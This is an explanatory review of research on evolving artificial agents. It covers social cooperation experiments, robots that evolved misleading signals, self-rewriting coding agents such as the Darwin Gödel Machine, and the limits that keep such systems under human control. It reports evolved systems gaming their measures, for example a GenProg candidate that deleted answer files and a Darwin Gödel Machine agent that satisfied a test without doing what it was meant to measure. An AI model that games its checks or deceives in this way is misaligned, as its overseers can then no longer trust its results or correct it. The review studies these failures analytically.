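Gemp and colleagues describe a more successful case, in which DeepMind agents watched an expert navigate and could recall the route later. The agents could learn from a single human demonstration, though they had never trained on human data. So artificial agents can learn by watching, at least when they are learning a route and their training is designed to teach imitation.

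Agents in the Minecraft-like world made heavy use of one another's crafting tables. When an agent used a table, it was the agent's own less than 10 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected if four agents picked tables at random. An agent earns a point for placing its first table and gains nothing from placing another, and the table stays where it is for anyone to use. This sharing helps every agent without requiring any of them to care about, or even notice, the others, so it is not evidence of generosity.

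Rewarding agents for either competition or cooperation lowered their performance in this world. Agents that could earn a point by attacking others kept further apart and completed fewer achievements. When all four agents shared one reward, they stayed closer together but also completed fewer achievements, probably because a shared reward makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its own actions helped.

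### Language-model agents among strangers

Agents built on language models start with a great deal of social knowledge because they have learned from human writing. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that tested how well such agents cope with strangers. The contest ran in Concordia, a simulator in which characters talk and act in plain text and another program, the game master, decides what happens.

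The contest used five kinds of situation: friends agreeing on a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to join a strike, village elders negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality show contestants playing a series of small dilemmas. The background characters followed common human patterns, such as unconditional kindness, stubbornness or cooperating only when others do. Entrants could practise on public scenarios, but the final ranking was based on 14 they had not seen.

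All 25 teams used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote only the surrounding code for memory, planning and prompts. The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible result in each scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a standard "rational agent". Scores dropped by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several teams said that their agents had done markedly better during practice, which suggests that the agents overfitted to familiar co-players, as in Melting Pot.

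These scores may understate what language models can do. Smith and colleagues chose Gemma 2 partly because it was cheap to run, and the model sometimes produced text irrelevant to the task. The agents also had not evolved or trained with one another, so the contest is better evidence of how hard it is to deal with strangers than of whether social pressure would teach agents to do so.

The best agents differed from the standard one mainly in their ability to persuade, which is as useful for bad ends as for good ones. More reassuringly, agents that a language model rated as fairer and more empathetic, based on their conversations, also tended to score higher. But Smith and colleagues designed most of the scenarios so that an agent does well only by finding gains that others share, so even a shrewd agent with no interest in fairness would have had strong reason to act fairly.

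In the strike scenario, cooperation also extends only to fellow workers, since cooperating means joining them against the boss.

### Human partners

Gemp and colleagues summarise one of the few direct tests with people, which used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare meals in a shared kitchen. Two agents that train together can develop private habits, such as always passing on the left, and a newcomer who doesn't know the habit gets in the way. DeepMind's method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains an agent with varied partners so that it can't rely on any single habit. The resulting agent worked well with both new artificial partners and humans, even though it was trained without human data.

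This shows real competence with strangers, and it suggests that the variety of an agent's companions matters more than how long it has lived among them. Gemp and colleagues report a similar result in social dilemmas, where agents trained in groups with mixed attitudes to other players' rewards learned more general and more successful strategies than agents from uniform groups.

However, both cooks in Overcooked are trying to serve the same meals. The result shows that an agent can work with a person whose interests match its own, but not how it would treat someone who obstructed it.

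### Kinship written into the reward

Agents that learn separately often fail to cooperate when their interests conflict, unless something enforces cooperation. In simple models of economic competition, Gemp and colleagues found that such agents discovered beneficial alliances only when they could sign contracts with one another. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* instead changes the agents' interests so that each one benefits when its relatives do.

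Each agent in the study has a short string of artificial genes. The similarity $h$ between two agents is the share of positions at which their genes match. After a game in which agent $i$ earns $P_i$ and its partner earns $P_j$, the agent's reward is

$$r_i^*=P_i+hP_j$$

The agents play the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player who cooperates loses $c$ and gives the partner $b$. Cooperating instead of defecting changes an agent's own reward by $hb-c$, whatever the partner does, so the agent should cooperate when $hb>c$. This is Hamilton's rule, the biologist W. D. Hamilton's condition for natural selection to favor helping relatives.

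In the first experiment, 64 agents, one for every combination of six genes with two variants each, learned how to treat each opponent. Their behaviour followed the rule closely. For instance, if an agent loses 1 point by helping and its partner gains 2.5, it should help anyone who shares at least three of its six genes, which means helping 41 of the other agents and defecting against the remaining 22. Without the kinship term in the reward, every agent defected against everyone.

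In the second experiment, agents could not recognise one another and had to treat all neighbours alike. They lived in eight groups of eight, with identical genes inside a group and an average of nine neighbours each. If a link between groups is a tenth as likely as a link within one, an agent has about five neighbours from its own group and four from others, and its average similarity to a neighbour is 0.75. Cooperation is then worthwhile when the benefit is more than 1.34 times the cost. If links are equally likely within and between groups, the average similarity falls to 0.49 and the benefit has to be about twice the cost. As this reasoning predicts, cooperation was more common when groups had fewer links to one another. Some cooperation also appeared without the kinship term, but it was less common.

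The study provides little evidence about social skill because its agents chose between only two actions. Its evidence about disposition is very clear, because how kind the agents were depended entirely on their reward. The agents in the first experiment also could not have handled a stranger, since each had learned a separate habit for every opponent and would have had none for a new one.

The proposed reward makes agents that share no genes indifferent to each other. This case matters most for people, because humans would have a similarity of zero to the agents unless a designer assigned them some genes. According to the study, agents are also likely to favour closer relatives over distant ones as resources run short.

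The study also outlines a larger world, not yet built, in which agents could move, fight and reproduce. Agents of type A might share 60 per cent of their genes with each of types B and C, which are enemies and share only 20 per cent with each other. Type A could try to make peace between them, or it could help one wipe out the other, because one surviving partner is worth more to it than none. Both plans require a fair amount of social intelligence, and the reward could favour either.

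### Robots that evolved to mislead

Evolution can make agents with the same bodies cooperative or deceptive, depending on which ones reproduce. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Dario Floreano and colleagues studied colonies of ten robots that looked for food in an arena that also contained poison. The food and poison both gave off red light, so a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see, but that had no preset meaning.

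Floreano and colleagues evolved colonies of either cloned or unrelated robots for 500 generations, selecting either the most successful individuals or the most successful colonies. Communication that helped the others find food evolved readily when the robots were closely related and when selection acted on whole colonies. When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they evolved to light up away from the food instead, and their colonies did worse as a result.

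Hamilton's rule explains the difference. All ten robots could not fit around the food, so a robot that signalled its location risked being crowded out. Suppose a robot loses 1 point by signalling honestly, and each of its nine companions gains half a point. If the companions are unrelated rivals, the signaller falls behind them, and selection favours keeping quiet. If they are clones, the signaller's genes lose 1 point through the signaller but gain 4.5 through its companions, so selection favours signalling. Selecting whole colonies has much the same effect even among unrelated robots, because the colony gains 3.5 points overall. The same reasoning applies to breeding experiments with hens and beetles.

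Sara Mitri, Floreano and Laurent Keller studied the competitive case further in 2009, in *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*. The robots quickly learned to find food while flashing their lights at random. Successful robots gathered around the food, which made the blue light brighter there, and others evolved to follow it. Because the light revealed the food's location by accident, selection began to favour robots that gave off less light near food. They never hid the information completely, because the less the light revealed, the less other robots could gain from it, and the weaker the pressure to conceal it became.

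This behaviour did not require an intention to deceive, and such simple controllers are very unlikely to have had one, but the misled robots still went without food. The competitive robots had interacted with others throughout their lives, and they learned from one another to mislead rivals and to avoid being followed.

The robot results agree with those from Melting Pot and the kinship study. Agents became socially competent under many arrangements, including purely selfish ones, though their competence often failed with strangers. They reliably helped others only when the arrangement made another's success count as their own, through a shared reward, shared genes or selection of the whole group. These experiments don't show whether agents would keep helping if the arrangement ended. Researchers could test this by training agents on a shared reward, then rewarding each agent only for its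 own success while it continues to learn, and measuring how long it keeps helping.

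## Evidence on capability growth: stalls, jumps and limits

Warnings about open-ended evolution often conflate three claims. The first is that agents' capabilities keep growing for as long as the system runs. The second is that they grow in jumps, so an agent can suddenly do something its parent could not. The third, and most alarming, is that they grow beyond anyone's control. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a system could jump ahead and then stall, or improve for years while its operators could still switch it off.

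### Parasites and counter-adaptations in Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray noted that instruction sets like Tierra's can carry out any computation, and inferred that evolving machine code should be able to reach any level of complexity. But the ability to carry out any computation shows only that suitable programs exist, and selection may never find them.

Selection did produce parasites. They had only about 45 instructions of their own, so they took little computation to copy and spread quickly. As ordinary hosts became rare, immune hosts gained an advantage and drove the parasites towards extinction, until new parasites evolved that could exploit the immune hosts.

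Some hosts then evolved to exploit parasites. When a parasite ran one of these hosts' code, the host captured the parasite's processor and used it to make extra copies of itself, according to Ray's page on *hyper-parasites*. Later programs could reproduce only in groups, by passing control to one another. Cheating programs then evolved that sat between the cooperating ones and took control just long enough to copy themselves.

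Nobody designed these abilities, so Tierra is good evidence that evolution can produce unplanned ones. But they all concerned copying, because Tierra selected for nothing else. Ray also reported a self-copying program of only 22 instructions that reproduced nearly six times as fast as the ancestor. Programs can't shrink forever, so gains in speed from shrinking had to end.

### Measuring whether evolution stalls

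In the early 1990s, the philosopher Mark Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard proposed a way to measure whether an evolving system keeps producing useful innovations. In its simplest version, every genotype carries a counter that rises by one for each time step it survives. Useful innovations tend to persist, so their counters reach high values. If $a_i(t)$ is the counter of genotype $i$, $D(t)$ the number of genotypes present and $\bar A(t)$ the average counter, the total activity is

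$$A(t)=\sum_i a_i(t)=D(t)\,\bar A(t)$$

Some genotypes survive by luck. To allow for this, the researchers also run a "neutral shadow", in which births and deaths happen at the same times as in the real run but to randomly chosen individuals. Only activity above the shadow's level counts as evidence of adaptation.

*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) found a long-term upward trend in total evolutionary activity in the fossil record, but not in two artificial worlds, Evita and Bugs. Evita resembles Tierra but blocks parasitism, so the result does not show how long Tierra's contest between hosts and parasites could have continued.

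Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, tested Echo, a simulated world in which agents fight, trade and mate. At favourable settings, new adaptations kept arriving, but the number of coexisting genotypes levelled off. In the fossil record, by contrast, the number of families of organisms kept rising. Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system at the time could match this growth.

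Their test is weaker evidence about capability than it seems. A world with room for 3,600 programs can never hold more than 3,600 genotypes at once, so every world of fixed size will fail a test that requires the number of genotypes to grow without limit. The formal definition also counts a quantity as unbounded only if it grows at least in proportion to time, so diversity that grew forever as the square root of time would count as bounded.

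Some systems did pass the test for unbounded activity. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built a series of toy models, the last of which passed, but he found the result so underwhelming that he concluded the test must be missing something. In 2001, the designer of an artificial world called Geb also reported a pass, then looked for weaknesses in the test. The measure tracks how many kinds of things persist, and that number can grow without any of them being more capable than what came before.

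### Complex functions from simple ones

Avida allows a more direct test, because its tasks have a known difficulty. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) studied the evolution of EQU, the hardest of the nine logic operations. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and marks the positions where they match. It takes at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. They started 50 populations from a program that could only copy itself, and gave larger rewards for harder operations. Performing NOT doubled a program's merit, while performing EQU multiplied it by 32.

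EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In 19 of these, the first program that could perform EQU differed from its parent by one mutation, and in the other four by two. Monitoring only for EQU would therefore have given no warning before it appeared.

In the population that Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, the first program to perform EQU appeared after 111 genetic changes in its line of descent. It needed 35 of its 60 instructions to perform EQU, and 22 of those also served simpler operations. In the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the parents of the first programs to perform it could already perform a median of seven of the eight simpler operations. Tracking those operations would have given an observer some warning that EQU might appear, but not when. The number of genetic changes before EQU ranged from 51 to 721, and the other 27 populations never evolved it during the experiment.

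When Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU and none of the simpler operations, EQU evolved in none of 50 populations, even though these produced nearly twice as many genotypes on average. Removing the reward for one or two of the simpler operations made little difference, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. Evolution could take many routes to EQU, provided that enough of the intermediate steps were useful, a condition that Ray's argument from universal computation leaves out.

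Progress sometimes also required a setback. In the same closely examined population, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU left the program unable to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When Lenski and colleagues reversed that mutation in the first EQU program, the program could no longer perform EQU. Keeping only the fittest program at each step would have eliminated this lineage.

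### Parasites in place of rewards

The experimenters had built those useful steps into the rewards. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) asked whether parasites could have the same effect. In their version of Avida, hosts earned no more for a harder operation than for an easy one. A parasite could infect a host only if both performed the same operation, and it then took 80 per cent of the host's processor time.

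EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them. Zaman and colleagues show that an arms race alone doesn't explain this difference. A hard operation gives no special protection in Avida, so hosts could have escaped by switching back and forth between two easy ones. The parasites prevented this because they kept the ability to attack old hosts. Individual parasites often performed four or five operations, so a host could escape only by performing one that no common parasite could yet perform, and the remaining operations were usually harder.

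To test this explanation, Zaman and colleagues ran a version in which only one mutant host or parasite survived each round. This removed the variety of parasites, and the hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites. In another version, they kept the mix of parasites fixed, and host complexity rose, but less than when the parasites could respond. When they removed all the parasites halfway through a run, the hosts ended up much less complex than those that still had parasites.

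A population can develop hard skills that nobody specifically rewarded, which supports those who expect unplanned capabilities. This result doesn't show that such growth continues indefinitely, because EQU was the hardest operation available. The hosts also didn't become more versatile, since most performed only one operation at a time.

DeepMind tried a far larger range of tasks in 2021 with XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world that generated games automatically. Each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 games across 4,000 worlds. The agents could take part in nearly all of the test games, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that they had not trained on. This was impressive generalisation for its time, but XLand's games all involved moving around and handling objects, and the agents' skills were limited to these activities.

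### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents, whose abilities matter outside a simulation. Müller and colleagues classify it differently from Boudry. It is named after computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test.

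Each agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which includes its tools, its prompts and the order in which it works. The model stays fixed, and the agents change only the code. A run proceeds as follows:

1. The archive starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and view or overwrite whole files.
2. The system chooses parents from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
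3. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of one of the parent's failures and proposes an improvement. The parent then makes this change to its own code, and the result is a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming problems. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents on the main benchmark get another 140.
5. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

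The parent choice determines how much the system explores. If an agent solves a share $\alpha_i$ of its problems and has $n_i$ working offspring, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

Among agents with no offspring, one that solves half its problems is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that solves a fifth. Once the stronger agent has nine working offspring and the weaker one still has none, their chances are almost equal.

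After 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 14 to 38 per cent on 50 problems from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had begun to try a problem several times and pick the best attempt. In the lineage that led to the best SWE-bench agent, the score twice fell below an earlier level before rising past it, much as happened in the successful lineage in Avida.

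### What the comparison runs add

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so only the latest working agent is the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

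The third row matters most for claims about runaway growth, in which better agents make better improvements and so produce still better agents. In that row, the original agent made every change, yet the system achieved about 60 per cent of the full system's gain. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on agents getting better at improving themselves. The remaining 40 per cent could be an early sign of such a feedback loop, but it could also partly reflect higher spending. The full system's SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs with a fixed modifier or no archive cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues say the fixed modifier's gains tapered off quickly, which makes it less likely that spending explains the whole difference.

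Some of the measured gain was also luck. The best agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 Polyglot problems used to select it but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, and its gain over the starting agent shrank from 24 points to 16.5. One would expect such a drop after choosing the highest of many scores on the same problems. The result was at least repeatable, with three Polyglot runs averaging 40.7 per cent on the 50 problems.

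SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them, and that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research institute, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. These faults make the absolute scores unreliable, but they explain the improvement less well, because the first and last agents used the same language model and faced the same kind of tests.

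Results on other tasks are better evidence that the agents had learned something general. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, although it had never trained on Polyglot. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 19 per cent for the starting agent with the same model. But when Zhang and colleagues gave the agent evolved on Polyglot two other models, it beat the starting agent by only about one percentage point with each.

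### Do the gains continue?

Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving. Most later work has tried to make the search more efficient. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes three of these systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent partly by how well its descendants do, Group-Evolving Agents combines improvements from different branches, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a reviewer alongside the coding agent. Agents usually base each change on a single attempt at a single task, so the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares results across tasks and lineages to find changes that help more generally.

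*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to make self-improvement compound. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, a hyperagent can also rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. Some hyperagents added a lasting memory and records of their own performance, and these changes carried over between domains. Hyperagents that evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots were also good at producing agents to grade mathematics, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes improvements.

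The *Hyperagents* experiments are the best evidence so far that a system can get better at making improvements, but as the paper states, they do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. On Polyglot, the hyperagents gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, though their method was not designed specifically for coding.

Self-editing also appears to have limits. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that SICA, another coding agent that edits itself, gained nothing over its underlying model on difficult mathematics and science questions, where scores levelled off at about 76 per cent. Better tools help a model navigate a large program, but they probably do little for questions it must reason through unaided.

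*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) claims a more general limit. If a system can draw only on a fixed model and other fixed resources, then an ordinary program with access to the same resources can simulate everything the system does, however often it rewrites itself. The system therefore can't solve any problem that is uncomputable with those resources. This provides little reassurance in practice, because the limit doesn't restrict speed, and writing software or breaking into a computer doesn't require solving uncomputable problems.

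### The cost of repeating evolution

Evolution run from scratch on a large enough scale might go much further than Tierra or Avida. Biological evolution took a vast amount of computing to produce human intelligence, if one counts the work done by animals' nervous systems. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating those nervous systems over a billion years of evolution, in a run lasting one year, would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations a second, or about $3\times10^{38}$ to $3\times10^{51}$ operations in total.

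Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in 2020 as one of several reference points for forecasting AI. She estimated that all the nervous systems alive at an average moment in the past together performed roughly $10^{25}$ operations a second, which gives a total of around $10^{41}$ operations since nervous systems appeared.

By comparison, Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, took about $5\times10^{26}$ operations. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times as large. If the compute used in the largest runs doubled every six months, it would take about 24 years to reach that figure.

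Neither estimate is a firm minimum, because most evolution took place in lineages that did not lead to human intelligence, such as those of worms and insects, and a designer could select for intelligence directly. On the other hand, Shulman and Bostrom point out that intelligent observers will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it fails to do so almost everywhere else, so a repeat might need many attempts.

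Starting with a trained language model avoids most of this searching because the changes it makes aren't random. The model learns from text written by people, so it benefits from human evolution and from knowledge built up over thousands of years. In the Avida experiment with rewards for every operation, each population tried about 12 million genotypes on average, and fewer than half of the populations found EQU. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced only 80 new agents in a run, and about half of them could still edit code. The two tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the results show how much a well-informed source of variation can reduce searching.

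The large amount of computation needed to repeat evolution is a good reason to doubt that an artificial-life world will soon produce human-level intelligence from scratch, but it is no reason to think that evolving agents built on language models will stay weak.

### The brakes people still hold

In every experiment described here, people decided how long the run lasted and what counted as success, and they could have stopped it. Whether capability growth could escape their control depends on which of these limits would stay in place if someone had a reason to loosen them.

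Money limits how many agents a developer can test. Zhang and colleagues spent about $350 to evaluate one agent on 60 SWE-bench problems. Testing 80 agents this way would have cost $28,000, not counting the cost of modifying their code. They spent less, $22,000, because they stopped testing agents that failed the first ten problems. But evaluating an agent on 60 Polyglot problems cost only $5 with a cheaper model, and even $22,000 is a small sum for a large company. The code is also public, so one developer's budget doesn't limit what others can spend on running it.

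Fixed tests let people decide which abilities lead to more offspring, but other abilities can still develop. Agents can learn to satisfy a test without doing what the test was meant to measure, as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did. Some newer systems also change outside the cycle of breeding and testing. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a problem.

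It is easier to give the system control over the rules for choosing parents. *Hyperagents* keeps these rules fixed in its main experiments but includes early results from letting the system improve them. Isolated test environments limit what agents can reach while they evolve, as long as the agents can't break out.

The frozen language model is probably the strongest constraint on capability growth, because it limits how much better tools and prompts can help. Zhang and colleagues envision agents that rewrite their own training code and produce new models, but left this out because training is so expensive. A laboratory that already trains such models could afford to remove this constraint.

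## Evidence on what evolved agents come to pursue

An evolved agent can behave badly because its score measures the wrong thing, because it has lost what earlier training taught it about avoiding harm, or because it has come to pursue something nobody intended. These failures can produce similar behavior, and people who warn about evolved agents often don't distinguish them. The most direct evidence about goals comes from experiments in which the goals evolve.

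### Inherited goals that guide learning

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether creatures could learn when natural selection was their only feedback. Their creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, walls, and trees to shelter in. Each creature inherited two small neural networks, an action network that chose its moves and an evaluation network that rated how good its situation was. Only the action network could change during the creature's life.

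If $E(x_t)$ is the rating of the situation at time $t$, the creature learns from the change in rating:

$$r_t = E(x_t)-E(x_{t-1})$$

A rise in the rating makes the creature more likely to repeat its last move in similar situations, and a fall makes it less likely to. Food and injury affect learning only through the inherited rating. A creature that rates carnivores highly will learn to approach them and will probably leave no descendants, so selection shapes what the survivors rate highly.

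Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together produced surviving populations more often than either did alone. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the original account left out the learning rates and any statistical tests. They rebuilt the world and ran each kind of creature 4,000 times, for at most 2,000 steps a run:

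| Kind of creature | Average time until the population died out | Runs with survivors at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 steps | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 steps | 8.7% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 steps | 3.3% |
| Random moves | 864 steps | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 steps | 2.3% |

The combination of evolution and learning again lasted longest, but only 6 per cent longer than learning alone, and evolution alone did worse than moving at random. A run of 2,000 steps may be too short for evolution to have much effect. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also tested creatures controlled by short lists of rules instead of networks. With learning alone, these lasted 1,149 steps, so in this world the type of controller mattered more than whether the goals had evolved.

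Survival times don't measure what the creatures came to value. A good inherited evaluation can also be lost, because selection preserves it only while behaviour depends on it. If later generations are born knowing how to find plants, as the Baldwin effect allows, a mutation that makes them dislike plants may do little harm at first and can spread by chance. Ackley and Littman let one well-adapted population run far beyond their original time limit, and it eventually died out.

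### Why the best goal can differ from fitness

It might seem that evolution should make agents value reproduction itself. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto explained in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) why it often shouldn't. They treated the choice of reward as a search problem. Let $A(R)$ be an agent that learns from reward $R$, $E$ an environment it might be born into, $h$ the history of its life there, and $F(h)$ its fitness. The best reward is

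$$R^*=\arg\max_R\ \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(R),E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

The formula selects whichever reward leads to the fittest life, so $R^*$ need not equal $F$. For an agent with unlimited foresight, fitness would work as well as any other reward. Real agents learn slowly, see only part of their surroundings and die, so a reward that directs them towards useful habits can work better than fitness.

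In one experiment, an agent lived in a small grid world with two boxes. Its fitness depended on how much food it ate, but food appeared in the boxes only in the second half of its life. The reward functions that led to the highest fitness rewarded the agent for opening boxes as well as for eating. An agent with such a reward function spent its early life opening empty boxes, which was useless at the time, but it had already learned the skill when the food appeared. An observer who saw only the first half of its life would have correctly concluded that the agent liked opening boxes.

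A reward chosen this way depends on the world where it was useful. Suppose an animal eats ten berries a day and needs 30 units of energy. In its home valley, a red berry gives 5 units and a green one gives 1. A newborn picks at random, eats five of each and gets exactly 30 units. An animal that has learned to prefer red eats nine red berries and one green one, and gets 46.

Some of these animals inherit a liking for red. They see the colour at once, so they learn to pick red berries in a day. Others inherit a liking for energy, but energy arrives only after digestion, so they need ten days to learn which berries provide it. Over a life of 30 days, the colour-lovers build up a surplus of 464 units and the energy-lovers 320. If the number of descendants is proportional to surplus, the colour-lovers leave 45 per cent more. If the two groups start out equal in number, fewer than one animal in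 a thousand is an energy-lover after 19 generations.

Then the animals move to a valley where red berries give nothing and green ones give 6 units. Newborns still break even by picking at random. But within a day the colour-lovers learn to eat nine red berries out of ten, get only 6 units a day, and starve. An energy-lover would have learned to eat green berries and done better than in the old valley, but there may be no energy-lovers left. The colour-lovers can learn as well as before and have the same inherited goal, but in the new valley, learning to pursue that goal kills them.

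*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) describes a simulated population whose reward functions changed during the agents' lives. The agents gave up a behaviour that they had at first found rewarding but that harmed them. Changing reward functions could also let agents drop a goal that their designer wanted them to keep.

### Habitats: reward programs that compete

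Language models can now write goals as computer code, which allows a much wider choice than a rating network with a few dozen weights. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, describe a Google DeepMind system that evolves reward programs. Each member of its population consists of a reward program and a policy, meaning a controller that has trained on that reward. A generation proceeds as follows:

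1. The system trains a new policy from scratch on each new reward. Policies that survived earlier generations stay as they are.
2. It scores every policy under every reward, not just the policy's own.
3. It removes the pairs that fail a survival rule.
4. One language model, the Planner, looks at the scores, chooses up to three parents for each new reward and describes the behaviour the new reward should encourage.
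5. A second language model, the Mutator, turns each description into code. The system checks that the code runs before adding the new reward to the population.

If $F[i,j]$ is the score of policy $i$ under reward $j$, pair $i$ survives only if

$$F[i,i]=\max_k F[k,i]\quad\text{and}\quad F[i,i]>F[\text{rand},i]$$

The policy must therefore be the best in the population at its own reward, and must also beat a policy that acts at random. With three invented pairs, the scores might look like this:

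| Policy | Reward for speed | Reward for jumping | Reward for staying upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinter | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Jumper | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Balancer | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Random | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The rule keeps the sprinter and the jumper but removes the balancer, along with its reward for staying upright, because the sprinter is better at staying upright. The rule favours goals that a policy can learn and that no other policy already serves better, whether or not anyone wants those goals. It would have removed the balancer's reward even if that reward had been the only one that penalised running into people.

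To measure diversity, Bolouri and colleagues rescale the scores under each reward to a range of 0 to 1 and compare the policies' rows. The distance is 0 between two policies whose scores are in the same proportions across the rewards, and 1 between two that score under entirely different rewards. In the example, the sprinter and the jumper are 0.73 apart, while the sprinter and the balancer are only 0.30 apart.

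Tests of the system used a card world with no built-in aim and three simulations of moving bodies. Final diversity averaged 0.38 across the four environments, compared with 0.22 for a version without the Planner and 0.16 for one that wrote each reward independently. In one run, the Planner generated the goal of a fast backward gallop, and a simulated cheetah learned to run backwards. In the card world, simple rewards for putting cards in ascending order developed into games involving prime numbers and divisibility. No person had chosen these aims, so language models can supply a population with workable goals that its designers did not specify.

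The learned policies were also reusable. Bolouri and colleagues sampled 15 surviving card policies from each run, trained a controller to switch between them, and gave it ten new tasks. After 10,000 practice games, the controller outperformed policies trained from scratch for 20,000 games in 62 per cent of comparisons. The version without the Planner did so in 53 per cent. With ten tasks and three runs, that gap is two or three comparisons out of 30.

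The evidence is also thin in other ways. The four environments are small, each result comes from three random seeds, and the main runs lasted 15 generations in the card world and six in the others. Each version wrote its own rewards, so the diversity figures come from different sets of goals. Bolouri and colleagues expect better language models to produce more varied populations. In the card world, the strongest of three Gemini models did produce the most diversity, but the newer of the two weaker models produced less than the older one.

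Habitats measures diversity and reuse, not safety, so its scores can't distinguish a harmless objective from a dangerous one if policies learn both equally well. The goals it evolves are explicit incentives external to the agents, and a high score under a reward doesn't establish what the policy would pursue elsewhere. Bolouri and colleagues warn that, outside controlled simulations, automated reward-writing could produce unintended goals, exploit flaws in evaluation or reduce human oversight.

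### Exploiting a faulty measure

Flaws in evaluation are the best-documented cause of unwanted behaviour in evolved systems. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose experiments went wrong in instructive ways.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would develop legs or move like snakes. They instead evolved to be tall and stiff and to fall over, which briefly made them fast, and some somersaulted to travel further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

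Patching the measure doesn't always work the first time. In a later project, Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some became tall towers that never moved. He then scored them on how high their initially lowest block rose from the ground. The new winners were long poles with a heavy head that toppled over and swung their feet into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times as high as before.

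Another case involved GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. Researchers scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the files, and the scoring program treated missing answers as a perfect match. The deletion gave other candidates perfect scores too, so the program responsible gained little advantage over them. A single variant had made the scores useless for guiding selection; selection had not gradually bred programs to delete files.

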